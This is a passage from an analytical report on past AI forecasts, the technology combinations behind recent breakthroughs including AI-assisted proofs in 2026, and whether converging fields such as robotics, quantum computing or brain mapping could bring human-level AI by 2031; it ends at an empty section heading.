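Since the theory of recombination can't supply dates, the best evidence comes from past forecasts. Four combinations lie behind much of AI's progress since 2012. A forecaster may never think of a combination, or she may know about it and underestimate how soon or how well it will work. The argument from unforeseen combinations relies on the first mistake. She can correct the second by taking visible evidence more seriously.

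| Parts, with the year each became available | First striking result | Wait after the last part |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional neural networks (1980s), graphics chips for general calculation (2007), the ImageNet picture collection (2009) | AlexNet, 2012 | 3 years |
| Archives of web text (2008), large clusters of chips (mid-2010s), the transformer (2017) | GPT-3, 2020 | 3 years |
| Reinforcement learning (1980s), maths problems with answer keys (2021), language models that reason in steps (2022) | OpenAI's o1, 2024 | Under 3 years |
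| The Lean proof checker (2013), reasoning models (2024), agents that work for hours (2025) | Navier–Stokes proof, 2026 | About 1 year |

The waits are approximate, because researchers usually have a crude version of a technology long before a good one. The four examples are also successes picked with hindsight, so they can't show how often a promising combination fails.

### Neural networks, graphics chips and ImageNet

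A convolutional network detects small patterns, such as edges, anywhere in a picture and combines them into larger ones. Banks used these networks to read cheques in the 1990s. Nvidia designed its graphics chips for video games, but in 2007 it released software that let programmers use them for other calculations. In 2009 Fei-Fei Li and colleagues published ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, and from 2010 researchers competed to sort its pictures into 1,000 categories.

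In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a convolutional network, AlexNet, on 1.2 million of these pictures, using two gaming graphics cards for less than a week. With five guesses per picture, AlexNet missed the right label 15.3% of the time. The next best entry missed it 26.2% of the time, although its designers had the same pictures. AlexNet had 60 million adjustable weights, so on a small collection it would have memorised the examples instead of learning general patterns. Training it on ordinary processors would have been impractically slow.

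Most specialists in computer vision did not expect this result. They hand-designed the features their programs looked for, and many regarded neural networks as outdated. Li had built ImageNet because she thought the field needed more data, not because she expected neural networks to succeed. But in 2011 Dan Cireșan and colleagues in Switzerland had used neural networks trained on graphics chips to win a contest in recognising traffic signs, and their system made fewer mistakes than people did. Anyone who followed such contests could have known about the combination a year earlier, though not how well it would work on ordinary photographs.

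### Transformers, web text and compute

Ashish Vaswani and seven colleagues, most of them at Google, introduced the transformer in 2017 as a better way to translate languages. For each word, a transformer calculates how relevant every other word in the passage is. Earlier language networks had to process words one after another, but a transformer processes them all at once during training, which suits graphics chips.

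OpenAI trained successively larger transformers on text from the web. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion weights in 2019, and GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020. GPT-3 could do a new task given a few examples in the user's request, with no further training. The full model added two-digit numbers correctly almost every time, while a version with 13 billion weights did so only about half the time. Both versions had the same basic design and were trained on the same text, so the difference came from the full model's greater size and the compute needed to train it.

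Forecasters could have seen part of this coming. In 2017 researchers at Baidu reported that errors fell along smooth curves as networks and datasets grew, and OpenAI published similar curves for language models months before GPT-3. Researchers could use these curves to predict how well a model would guess the next word, but not which abilities would come with better guessing. Few people had expected models to learn from examples in the request. AI researchers surveyed in 2016 gave a median date of about 2026 for an AI that could write a good high-school essay, but teachers were worrying about such essays within weeks of ChatGPT's launch in late 2022.

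### Language models and checkable answers

In reinforcement learning, a system tries something and, if it succeeds, receives a reward that makes it more likely to act that way again. To apply this to mathematics, developers have a language model write many attempts at a problem. A computer compares each final answer with the answer key, and training then makes the model more likely to use the kind of reasoning found in the correct attempts.

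The method needs a model that is already fairly good, because a model that never succeeds gets no reward to learn from. If each attempt has a chance p of being right, the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁶.

Reinforcement learning had existed for decades, but it could do little for mathematical reasoning until language models were good enough to succeed sometimes. If a model has a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in 16 independent attempts is 1.6%. If the chance per attempt is 20%, it is 97%. A combination can therefore look useless for years and then start working quickly, even though the method itself hasn't changed.

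OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, solved 74% of the problems in a qualifying exam for the American mathematical Olympiad team at the first attempt, compared with 12% for the company's earlier GPT-4o. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, provided a cleaner comparison in January 2025. It trained a language model with this kind of reinforcement learning alone, and the model's score on the same exam rose from 15.6% to 71%.

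This combination surprised specialists less than the first two. Several groups had published early versions by 2022. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project had described something like it in 2021, though he expected it around 2026.

### Proof checkers and teams of agents

Lean is a program that checks mathematical proofs. The user writes a proof in Lean's language, and Lean accepts it only if every step follows from the ones before. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) dates Lean's introduction to 2013.

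The idea of joining Lean to AI is also old. In 2019 a group of AI researchers and mathematicians proposed the "grand challenge" of building an AI that could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by writing proofs in Lean. Google DeepMind reached silver-medal standard with such a system in 2024. The company Harmonic had released a mathematical AI connected to Lean by October 2025, according to a list of milestones kept by Lean FRO, which develops Lean. That month, a Lean proof that people produced largely by prompting an AI settled one of the many problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

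A checker helps because it stops errors from accumulating. Without one, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time has only about a 1 in 38,000 chance of completing a 100-step proof correctly. If Lean rejects every wrong step and the model can try each step up to five times, a step fails with probability 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000, and the whole proof succeeds 99.9% of the time.

A checker also makes large teams much more useful. If one agent in 5,000 finds the key idea for a proof, the chance that at least one of 10,000 independent agents finds it is

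1 − (1 − 1/5,000)^10,000 ≈ 86%.

But if one in 20 of 10,000 agents writes a convincing proof that is wrong, mathematicians would have to find about two good proofs among 500 bad ones. Lean, a proof checker, can separate the good from the bad. In practice, agents built on the same model share its blind spots, so 10,000 of them amount to fewer than 10,000 independent attempts.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

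Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth three-dimensional flow that obeys the Navier–Stokes equations could "blow up", reaching infinite speed in finite time. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that it could, and the company published a written proof and a version in Lean. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) reports that the effort used 10,000 agents and took 88 hours. If every agent ran throughout, that is 880,000 agent-hours, or 440 working years at 2,000 hours a year.

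The flow in OpenAI's proof blows up under a smooth outside force, which the official statement of the problem allows. In November Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the stronger result that a flow can blow up with no outside force. They also used AI heavily and checked their proof in Lean.

Credit for the September result is in dispute. Buckmaster and Alpöge had been extending an approach developed by two other mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Terence Tao (2026), a leading mathematician, explained the approach in a post on the day of OpenAI's announcement. It starts with a slow, large-scale flow and adds small, rapid ripples in one place. The large flow amplifies the ripples until they dominate, and the next round adds finer ripples on top. If each round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into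 a finite time, because 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2.

According to Live Science, Buckmaster thinks OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his and Alpöge's unpublished work. OpenAI denies any connection (Mills 2026, *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*). Alpöge and Buckmaster published their own results hours before OpenAI's announcement. They held one back because Lean had not finished checking it, according to Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science. The dispute affects how much of the strategy we should credit to the AI. If Buckmaster is right, a human research programme was part of the combination, and a forecaster would have needed to follow fluid mechanics as well as AI to foresee it.

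### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns a function whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers occur. On 20 November 2026 Alpöge announced a proof found with Claude. It runs to 17 million lines of Lean, probably more Lean than people had ever written, as Williams (2026) points out in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Within a day, volunteers had confirmed that the Lean version stated the right problem and had run the proof through several independent checkers. Two of these come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof, according to the Lean community's statement, quoted in Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026).

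The argument is itself a combination. It descends from a method that Sergei Stepanov used in the 1960s for a related question, in a setting where polynomials play the part of whole numbers. To count certain points, Stepanov built a polynomial that was zero many times over at each of them. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, so if it vanishes m times over at each of N points, then

N × m ≤ D.

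If the degree is 1,000 and each point has ten repeated zeros, there can be at most 100 points. The difficulty is that repeated zeros are a concept from calculus, and whole numbers have no obvious equivalent.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of how they got around this. Alpöge had the idea of combining two lines of thought that worked in a simplified setting, and found the corresponding full-scale setting. Claude then took the lead and proposed a long chain of "theta lifts", which carry functions from one part of number theory to another, with each link imitating a repeated zero. For prime numbers up to X, the chain has about √X links, or about 1,000 when X is 1 million. Alpöge's timeline runs from a related OpenAI announcement on 6 October to 16 November, less than six weeks.

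Tao had said in a March interview that a proof would probably need either a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. After an early look at the result, he wrote in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that it seemed to draw on several advanced parts of number theory and geometry. Mathematicians will need much longer to say which of its ideas are new. They are also examining an unfinished draft of more than 900 pages by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who worked without AI. If that draft is correct, people might have settled the question on their own at about the same time.

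Outsiders know far more about these proofs than about how the companies found them. Anyone can download the Lean files and check them. The number of agents used for Navier–Stokes and the hours they ran are also public, and Alpöge has described who contributed what to the Riemann proof. But both proofs came from internal models, so nobody outside could repeat the search when the results appeared. We therefore can't tell how much of the success came from the size of the team, the checker or a better model. If it came mostly from a better model, other fields might benefit soon, but if it came mostly from constant checking, the gains may stay in fields where a computer can check the work.

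### What the 2022 tournament missed

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran one of the most careful tests of AI forecasts. Hadshar reports in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that 169 people took part over four months. Eighty were superforecasters, who had proved accurate on shorter-term questions, mostly about politics and economics. The other 89 were experts in AI or in other large-scale risks. Participants worked in teams, wrote down their reasons and could win prizes for good ones.

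The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, with a median date of 2035. The AI specialists gave an 8.6% chance, with a median of 2030. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached gold-medal standard by solving five of the six problems. They wrote their proofs in ordinary language, without Lean, so this was a success for the third combination in the table, not the fourth.

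One question isn't enough to show which group forecasts better. The specialists gave the Olympiad result about 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did (8.6% against 2.3%), but both groups thought it very unlikely. The institute found the same pattern across four AI tests, including the Olympiad. On average, the specialists had given what happened a 24.6% chance, and the superforecasters 9.7%.

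The grand challenge of 2019 had already named one route to a gold medal. By the time the tournament closed on 31 October 2022, its forecasters also had strong public evidence that AI was getting better at mathematics faster than expected, and most of them gave it too little weight. In February, OpenAI reported that a language model joined to Lean had solved two problems adapted from the Olympiad. In June, Google's Minerva, a language model trained further on technical text, scored 50% on a standard set of competition problems. Forecasters recruited by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt had predicted less than 13% for that month.

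The forecasters did consider surprises in their written arguments. Hadshar's summary lists quantum computing "or other novel technology" as a reason to expect AI sooner, and unforeseen obstacles as a reason to expect it later. Other arguments for long timelines were a shortage of training data, the difficulty of generalising and the poor record of earlier AI forecasts. A forecaster who allows for surprises in both directions and gives them equal weight will leave the forecast unchanged.

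The superforecasters also put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 1%, with the test being whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would agree that it had arrived. They had underestimated AI on shorter-term questions, so a sceptic can't rely much on their general skill, though this forecast may still prove right. Hadshar reports that their answers were also inconsistent. About 26% of them thought AGI was at least as likely as not to arrive by 2070, yet about 38% agreed that it would arrive by 2072.

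### Eighteen months of underestimates

Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) reviewed forecasts for the previous year and a half. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, since what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

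| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath | 32% at the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% at the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours at the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with help from AI | 4% at the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
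| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic together | $90 billion at the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecasts were more bullish than most. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on national output or employment by now.

Forecasters were most wrong about mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 published AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for an AI to solve a Millennium Prize-type problem, and an AI did so less than two years later. Todd had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted such progress in 2025, and Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

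In March 2025 Todd listed all the parts of the combination: training on more text, reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and software for agents. Todd argued that all four would continue to drive progress until 2028, but expected AI to do much better on hard problems with known answers than on problems that need a new insight. The difference turned out to be small, at least in mathematics.

Two further errors affected the numerical forecasts. First, AI progress had sped up in 2024, and Todd couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so many of the forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Second, Todd misread small gains at low scores. A rise from 2% to 4% is only two points, but it doubles the odds of a correct answer. If the odds keep doubling, the next scores are about 8%, 14%, 25%, 40%, 57%, 72%, 84% and 91%. Adding two points each time would give only 20%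 at the end of that series.

These misses come from one period of unusually fast progress, so many of them share a cause, and they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent errors would be. Some forecasts for the period were too high. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) mentions a survey whose respondents expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults, by the end of 2025, but the best score was 81%.

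### Two scenarios by Daniel Kokotajlo

Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like* in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. It describes AI progress year by year, so readers can compare it with events. In its scenario for 2023, the largest models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. OpenAI's Sam Altman has said that GPT-4, released that year, cost more than $100 million. Kokotajlo also expected the United States and China to fight over chips with export controls, which the American government introduced in October 2022. For 2026 he imagined useful AI assistants that combined the general knowledge of language models with the goal-directed behaviour of game-playing AI.

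This last prediction is the best example of someone naming a major combination early. Kokotajlo thought the technique would come from Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, which he expected AI to play at expert level in 2025. In November 2022, Meta announced a system that played it about as well as strong amateurs, but the technique that mattered came mostly from mathematics and programming. He correctly predicted what would be combined but not where the technique would come from, and his date was somewhat late. He also expected AI propaganda to divide the internet into separate political territories, but little of that has happened.

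The scenario is famous because so much of it came true, and people have forgotten the many other scenarios that proved wrong. It still shows that a careful person could foresee the third combination in 2021 by asking what each technology lacked and whether another had it.

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo wrote with Eli Lifland and others, erred in the opposite direction. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo graded its predictions for 2025 and found that the quantities they could measure had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July a preliminary update had raised this figure to about 75%. They graded their own work, but they published every prediction and result in a spreadsheet.

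Individual results varied widely around the average. OpenAI's revenue rate reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, below the scenario's prediction of 85%. AI was also speeding up research less than predicted, partly because the group lowered its estimate of how much AI had been helping at the start. Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of the group's intended model, but only 0.66 times the pace of its published curve, which contained an error.

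Dividing the scenario's waiting time by the pace converts such a grade into dates. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, showed AI going from fully automated programming to superintelligence during 2027, about 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, that becomes 32 to 51 months, from the end of 2027 to the middle of 2029. At 75%, it runs from about August 2027 to the end of 2028. This assumes a constant pace, and Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower growth in compute and staff to cause further delays unless AI sped up the research.

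The scenario was too fast, but it was closer than most forecasts that assumed little would change. At 65% of its pace, an event two years away in the scenario would take about three years. That is a much smaller error than a forecast of 2054 for something that happens in 2026.

### Unforeseen combinations or underrated trends?

The evidence fits the second explanation better, particularly since 2022. If forecasters had only overlooked a combination, they should have predicted steady quantities such as revenue well and missed only the sudden leaps. Instead, their forecasts were too low for both. The combinations behind the recent results were also public. By the time forecasters made most of the predictions in Todd's review, anyone could use a reasoning model, and researchers had been connecting AI to Lean for years.

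The Riemann hypothesis is the clearest case. In May 2026 an OpenAI model settled a fairly well-known Erdős conjecture about distances between points. On 3 September Tao wrote that a mainly AI-generated solution to Navier–Stokes was an "increasingly realistic" scenario, and five days later OpenAI published one. In October it released 706 more results at once. Yet the Metaculus forecast for Riemann was still in the 2040s in July and about 2035 just before the announcement, though Mowshowitz warns that many forecasters there don't keep their forecasts up to date. Tao had recently guessed 2050 for a proof with AI's help.

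Superforecasters did better this time. Williams reports that they gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026, which was bold for problems that had gone unsolved for decades. By comparison, a median solution date of 2035 with a constant hazard rate implies only about a 1% chance of a solution in the last six weeks of 2026.

Even so, the two explanations overlap. The trend that Todd underestimated had steepened in 2024 largely because reinforcement learning on checkable answers had started to work. Someone extending the existing curves in 2022 would have missed that change. The argument from unforeseen combinations is therefore strongest for long-range forecasts. It is also stronger for the two older cases, since few people in 2009 expected game chips to transform image recognition, and few in 2017 expected a translation method to produce a general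 assistant. But even in those cases, someone had usually demonstrated a smaller version at least a year earlier.

Forecasters can also overcorrect. Mowshowitz recounts that a prediction market on whether P versus NP, another Millennium problem, would be settled before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50% in the week after the Riemann announcement. He thought 5% was too low but that the jump was an overreaction.

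### Expected combinations that came late

Driverless cars combine cameras, laser sensors, detailed maps and neural networks, and almost everyone in the field foresaw them. Google began its project in 2009, and in 2012 its co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would have access to self-driving cars within five years. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road by the following year. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a service without safety drivers to the public in part of Phoenix in October 2020. By spring 2025 it was giving about 250,000 paid rides a week, but only in a handful of American cities.

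Part of the delay comes from the difficulty of proving that a car is safe. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND worked this out in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Americans were dying at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car is no worse, a company needs enough miles without a death that a car with the human rate would have only a 5% chance of doing as well. That number is about 3 divided by the rate, or

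3 / (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles.

"Driving to Safety", a 2016 RAND report, estimated that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that their fatality rate is no higher than that of human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance, and any major change to the software could mean starting again.

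Radiology is a second example. In 2016 Hinton, who had helped to build AlexNet, said that people should stop training radiologists because neural networks would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals are still training radiologists, although networks have become very good at spotting particular diseases in scans. A radiologist also decides what a finding means for a patient and discusses it with other doctors. Hinton had been right about neural networks when most experts were wrong, but that did not make him a reliable judge of how quickly the next combination would change a profession.

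Combinations thus tend to progress faster than forecast where a computer can easily check the result and almost nothing is lost when an attempt fails, and more slowly where each test takes months or a mistake can kill someone. AGI as defined here needs no robot body, so it may take less time than the delays in driverless cars suggest. But much of the cognitive work it would have to do, such as advising a patient or running a project, has no known correct answer to check against, so the record in mathematics is a poor guide to how soon AI will do that work well.

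## Could technologies outside today's AI bring human-level AI sooner?

Most of the combinations behind AI's recent successes joined one computing technology to another. People who expect technology to surprise us often mean something broader, usually called convergence, in which robots, quantum computers, brain implants and biotechnology advance together until they do something none could do alone. For convergence to bring AGI by 2031, a technology from outside AI would have to remove an obstacle that AI companies can't remove as quickly by themselves. Few of the usual candidates look able to do that in time.

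### Two lists of converging technologies

The idea became popular through *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance* (2002), which Mihail Roco and William Bainbridge edited for two US government agencies. Its contributors argued that nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules), biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science (the study of the mind) would increasingly share tools, because scientists could now study and change matter at the scale where all four fields meet.

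"Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance" (2002) focused more on improving people than on building machines to match them. Among the benefits it listed as possible within 10 to 20 years were fast, direct links between brains and machines, which would transform factory work. By 2022, only a few dozen people had brain implants of this kind, nearly all of them patients in medical research.

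The World Economic Forum's *Technology Convergence Report* (2025) has a more commercial purpose. It covers eight fields: AI, computing, engineering biology, robotics, advanced materials, energy, quantum technology and "spatial intelligence", which includes software that interprets three-dimensional spaces. The Forum calls the joining of technologies "combination" and uses "convergence" for the next stage, when firms use the new technology to enter one another's markets.

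The World Economic Forum matched 238 components from these fields, which allow 28,203 possible pairs, and filtered the results down to 23 patterns. It kept patterns that already had established applications and recent breakthroughs. According to the preface (Ezzat, Jurgens and Li, 2025), the work drew on a network of experts and a survey of 2,000 senior executives. This method is a sensible way to advise a company on what to buy next year, but it is bound to miss a combination that nobody has tried.

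The Forum deserves some credit for including "multi-agent autonomy" among its 23 patterns 15 months before a team of AI agents produced the Navier–Stokes proof. But the proof came from combining agents with a proof checker, and no pattern on the list joins the two.

### Robots with large AI models

A robot controlled by a large AI model could help answer LeCun's objection that AI lacks an understanding of the physical world, because the robot would see the effects of its own actions. Engineers now build robots around vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into movements. In *8 technologies, '3Cs' and one new innovation paradigm*, Bheemaiah and Kuang (2025) describe how makers of phones, drones and cars are applying their expertise to humanoid robots. The World Economic Forum cites a projection that yearly shipments of humanoids will grow from 18,000 in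 2025 to more than a million by 2030, more than doubling each year on average.

Even 18,000 robots could collect a huge amount of data. Suppose each works eight hours a day and records two megabytes a second, the rate LeCun assumes for a child's eyes. Together they record

18,000 × 8 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 10¹⁵ bytes

a day, about ten times what LeCun's four-year-old has seen in a lifetime. The amount of data is therefore unlikely to be the main problem. A robot that moves boxes all day mostly records boxes, and one without good touch sensors learns little about touch.

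So far, AI models have helped robots much more than robots have helped AI models. In 2023 Google DeepMind took a model trained on pictures and text from the web and trained it further on robot data. It succeeded at 62% of unfamiliar tasks, compared with 32% for the company's earlier robot model. For robots to bring AGI closer, practice with objects would have to make models better at cognitive work, such as finding the flaw in a building plan. Researchers could discover such an effect well before 2031 and without a million robots, which makes robotics the strongest candidate here.

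Progress may still be slow. According to the World Economic Forum's *Technology Convergence Is Redefining Competitive Advantage* (2026), the biggest barrier is now connecting AI and other digital tools with real-world operations, rather than making any individual breakthrough.

### Brain-inspired chips

Neuromorphic (brain-inspired) chips put memory next to many simple processing units, so fetching data takes less time and energy. Like nerve cells, these units do little until a signal arrives. If such chips could run large AI models on much less electricity, they would ease the power shortage that may slow AI in the early 2030s.

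Intel's Hala Point, a neuromorphic system from 2024, has 1.15 billion artificial neurons and draws at most 2,600 watts. About 75 of these systems would match the human brain's roughly 86 billion neurons and draw up to about 195 kilowatts, a tiny fraction of what a large AI data centre uses. An AI company could easily afford that. But artificial neurons are far simpler than real ones, and nobody knows how to connect 86 billion of them so that they think.

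Some neuromorphic chips can adjust their connections while they run, and supporters hope this will make continual learning possible. But ordinary chips can also change a model's weights at any time. Developers freeze the weights partly because further training tends to damage the model's existing abilities, and a different chip doesn't provide a better rule for deciding which weights to change.

Neuromorphic chips would matter by 2031 only if they could train or run leading models far more cheaply than Nvidia's chips do, and soon enough for factories to produce them in huge numbers. The leading models of 2026 all use more conventional hardware. Neuromorphic chips may well save power in sensors and small devices, but they add little to the chance of AGI by 2031.

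### Quantum computing

Some forecasters in the 2022 tournament gave quantum computing as a reason to expect AI sooner, presumably because they hoped it would provide much more computing power. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can be in a mixture of 0 and 1 until someone measures them. A full description of n qubits can take 2ⁿ numbers, but measuring them gives only n ordinary bits, so 200 qubits can't be used to store an enormous AI model. A quantum program has to make the wrong answers cancel out before the measurement, and researchers know how to get a large gain in speed this way only for certain problems, such as factoring large numbers and simulating molecules.

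For searching through unstructured possibilities, the best available gain is much smaller. Grover's algorithm, a quantum search method, finds one item among N in about √N steps instead of about N. If each quantum step takes s times as long as an ordinary one, the quantum computer is faster only when

N > s².

If quantum steps are 100 million times slower than classical ones, a quantum computer is faster only when the search covers more than 10¹⁶ possibilities. Training a language model is also a different kind of task from search. The model learns from trillions of words, which a quantum computer would also have to load.

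Quantum hardware has improved. In December 2024 Google showed on a 105-qubit chip that adding qubits can reduce errors instead of increasing them, and IBM plans to have a machine with 200 error-corrected qubits in 2029. Bheemaiah and Kuang suggest, realistically, that such machines might work alongside ordinary computers to model complex materials. Better materials could eventually lead to better AI chips, but getting a material from simulation to factory takes years. For quantum computing to matter by 2031, someone would have to find a quantum method that greatly speeds up the training of neural networks and then build a machine large enough to run it, and both are unlikely in five years.

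### Mapping and copying the brain

Whole-brain emulation would mean mapping a human brain's cells and connections in detail and simulating them on a computer. A working copy would remove all the sceptics' obstacles at once, because people can already learn on the job and know when they are unsure.

In early 2020, researchers published a map of about 25,000 neurons in a fruit fly's brain. In October 2024, the FlyWire project published a map of a whole adult fly brain, with about 139,000 neurons. The number of neurons mapped had doubled roughly every 1.9 years. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's, so a complete human map would take about 19 more doublings, or until about 2060 at the same pace. A trend based on two maps is very crude, but finishing a human map by the end of 2031 would require a doubling every four or five months.

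A map of a brain's wiring is also only a first step towards simulating it. Biologists have had a wiring diagram of the 302 neurons in a millimetre-long worm since 1986, but they still can't simulate everything the worm does. The diagram shows which cells connect, but not how strongly they affect one another or how experience changes them.

Neuroscience is more likely to help by supplying an idea. If biologists worked out how a brain stores a new memory without losing old ones, AI researchers might be able to copy the principle and solve continual learning without a complete map of the brain. Convolutional networks similarly drew on experiments from around 1960 on how cats see, but the first such network came about 20 years later. A discovery of this kind could come next year or in 2050, so it deserves a small probability in a forecast for 2031.

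### Brain–computer interfaces

A brain–computer interface records activity in the brain and turns it into commands. It could make people better at using AI, but it wouldn't make the AI more capable. In 2023 researchers at Stanford reported that a woman who could no longer speak clearly had communicated at 62 words a minute through an implant. People talk at about 160 words a minute, so a researcher who can speak normally can give an AI instructions faster by voice.

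Brain-computer interfaces might also record tacit knowledge, such as what a nurse notices before a patient gets worse. That would require recordings from thousands of skilled, healthy people, few of whom would agree to brain surgery. Sensors outside the skull are safer but pick up a much weaker signal. Decoding a person's judgement is also far harder than decoding an intended movement. This is the weakest candidate for bringing AGI by 2031.

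### An Army study from April 2020

An old list of predicted convergences is useful because we can check it. In *Estimation of Technology Convergence by 2035*, Delcour, Duncan and colleagues (2020) asked how, when and where eight fields of technology were likely to converge in ways relevant to the US Army over the next 15 years. The fields were AI, biotechnology, quantum technology, nanotechnology, neurotechnology, autonomous technology, robotics and information technology. The team, four military officers and a diplomat at the US Army War College, had 24 weeks, interviewed specialists and described themselves as non-experts.

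They identified 31 innovations that they thought likely and wrote that these could produce about 1.7 × 10⁴⁶ possible outcomes. This number is 31³¹, which counts the ways to fill 31 places in order when any innovation can fill any place, or even all of them. The number of different sets of two or more innovations is far smaller:

2³¹ − 31 − 1 = 2,147,483,616.

The mistake makes little practical difference. At one minute per set, it would still take about 4,000 years to consider them all.

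Delcour and colleagues narrowed the field with structured group discussion, analysis of trends, intuition and a network method called eigenvector analysis. In its standard form, this method gives each item in a network the score

score = (1/λ) × (the sum of the scores of all the items linked to it),

where λ is a constant that makes the scores consistent with one another. An item ranks high if it has links to other high-ranking items. Suppose A has links to B, C and D, and B also has a link to C. Then λ is about 2.17, and if A scores 1, B and C score 0.85 and D scores 0.46. D has only a third as many links as A but nearly half its score, because its one link is to the most important item.

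The team concluded from their network that robotics, AI and autonomous systems would benefit most from innovations across the eight fields, while nanotechnology and neurotechnology would mainly help the others. But this method can rank only the technologies the analysts included, so it misses any they left out, however important those later become.

They ended up with six convergences:

- a secure quantum internet running over faster fibre-optic networks, with AI managing the traffic
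- smart lenses, implants and other interfaces that replace touchscreens
- cities that run their services through linked AI systems
- colonies of robots in deserts, in the oceans and in space
- small, stealthy robots that work in swarms
- machines that find minerals and make weapon parts in remote places

### How the dated forecasts turned out

Most of the six convergences are dated 2030 or 2035, so it is too early to judge them. But the team also made forecasts about individual technologies, 11 of which had come due by the end of 2025. They used "likely" to mean a probability of 56% to 70%, and "highly likely" to mean 71% to 85%. Four of the 11 forecasts are too vague to score, including one that "initial" smart cities would exist by 2025, and the other seven did badly.

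| Forecast | Stated probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scalable room-temperature quantum repeater by 2022 | 71–85% | Missed |
| US approval of smart contact lenses by 2025 | 71–85% | Missed for electronic lenses |
| Graphene solves quantum computers' scaling and heat problems by 2025 | 71–85% | Missed |
| Quantum internet connects several US national laboratories by 2025 | 56–70% | Missed, apart from experimental links |
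| Fully autonomous air taxis in large cities by 2025 | 56–70% | Mostly missed; China licensed limited pilotless passenger flights in 2025 |
| Gene drives, which spread a chosen gene through a wild species, in use against pests by 2025 | 56–70% | Missed |
| AI speeds up the development of new materials by 2025 | 56–70% | Correct |

At the midpoints of these ranges, about five of the seven forecasts should have come true. Only the materials forecast clearly did, and Delcour and colleagues themselves described AI that was already speeding up such work in 2018.

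A quantum repeater extends the distance over which a network can send fragile quantum signals. The team promised a "scalable" repeater in their heading, but only a prototype in the text beneath it. They had visited Qunnect, a company in New York State that was developing the parts. Qunnect later sold a quantum memory that works at room temperature, but this is only one component of a repeater.

The forecast for contact lenses relied heavily on Mojo Vision, a company developing a lens with a built-in display. The company stopped work on the lens in January 2023 after struggling to raise money. But the team's definition of a smart lens was broad enough to include lenses that release medicine, and the US regulator approved one for itchy eyes in 2022. A generous judge could count the forecast as half right.

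The team was sometimes too cautious. They expected regulators to approve an artificial limb or similar device controlled by brain signals read outside the skull between 2023 and 2027. US regulators authorised a hand brace of this kind, for people recovering from a stroke, in April 2021. The team also expected Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, to build a 100-qubit quantum computer by 2030. Alibaba closed its quantum laboratory in 2023, but IBM had already passed 100 qubits in 2021.

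Quantum computing also shows that a forecast can be right about a technology but wrong about its effects. Delcour and colleagues expected AI to start benefiting when general-purpose quantum computers reached 128 stable qubits with less noise. IBM passed 128 qubits in 2022, though the qubits were still noisy, and quantum computing has not noticeably affected AI.

### What the Army study left out

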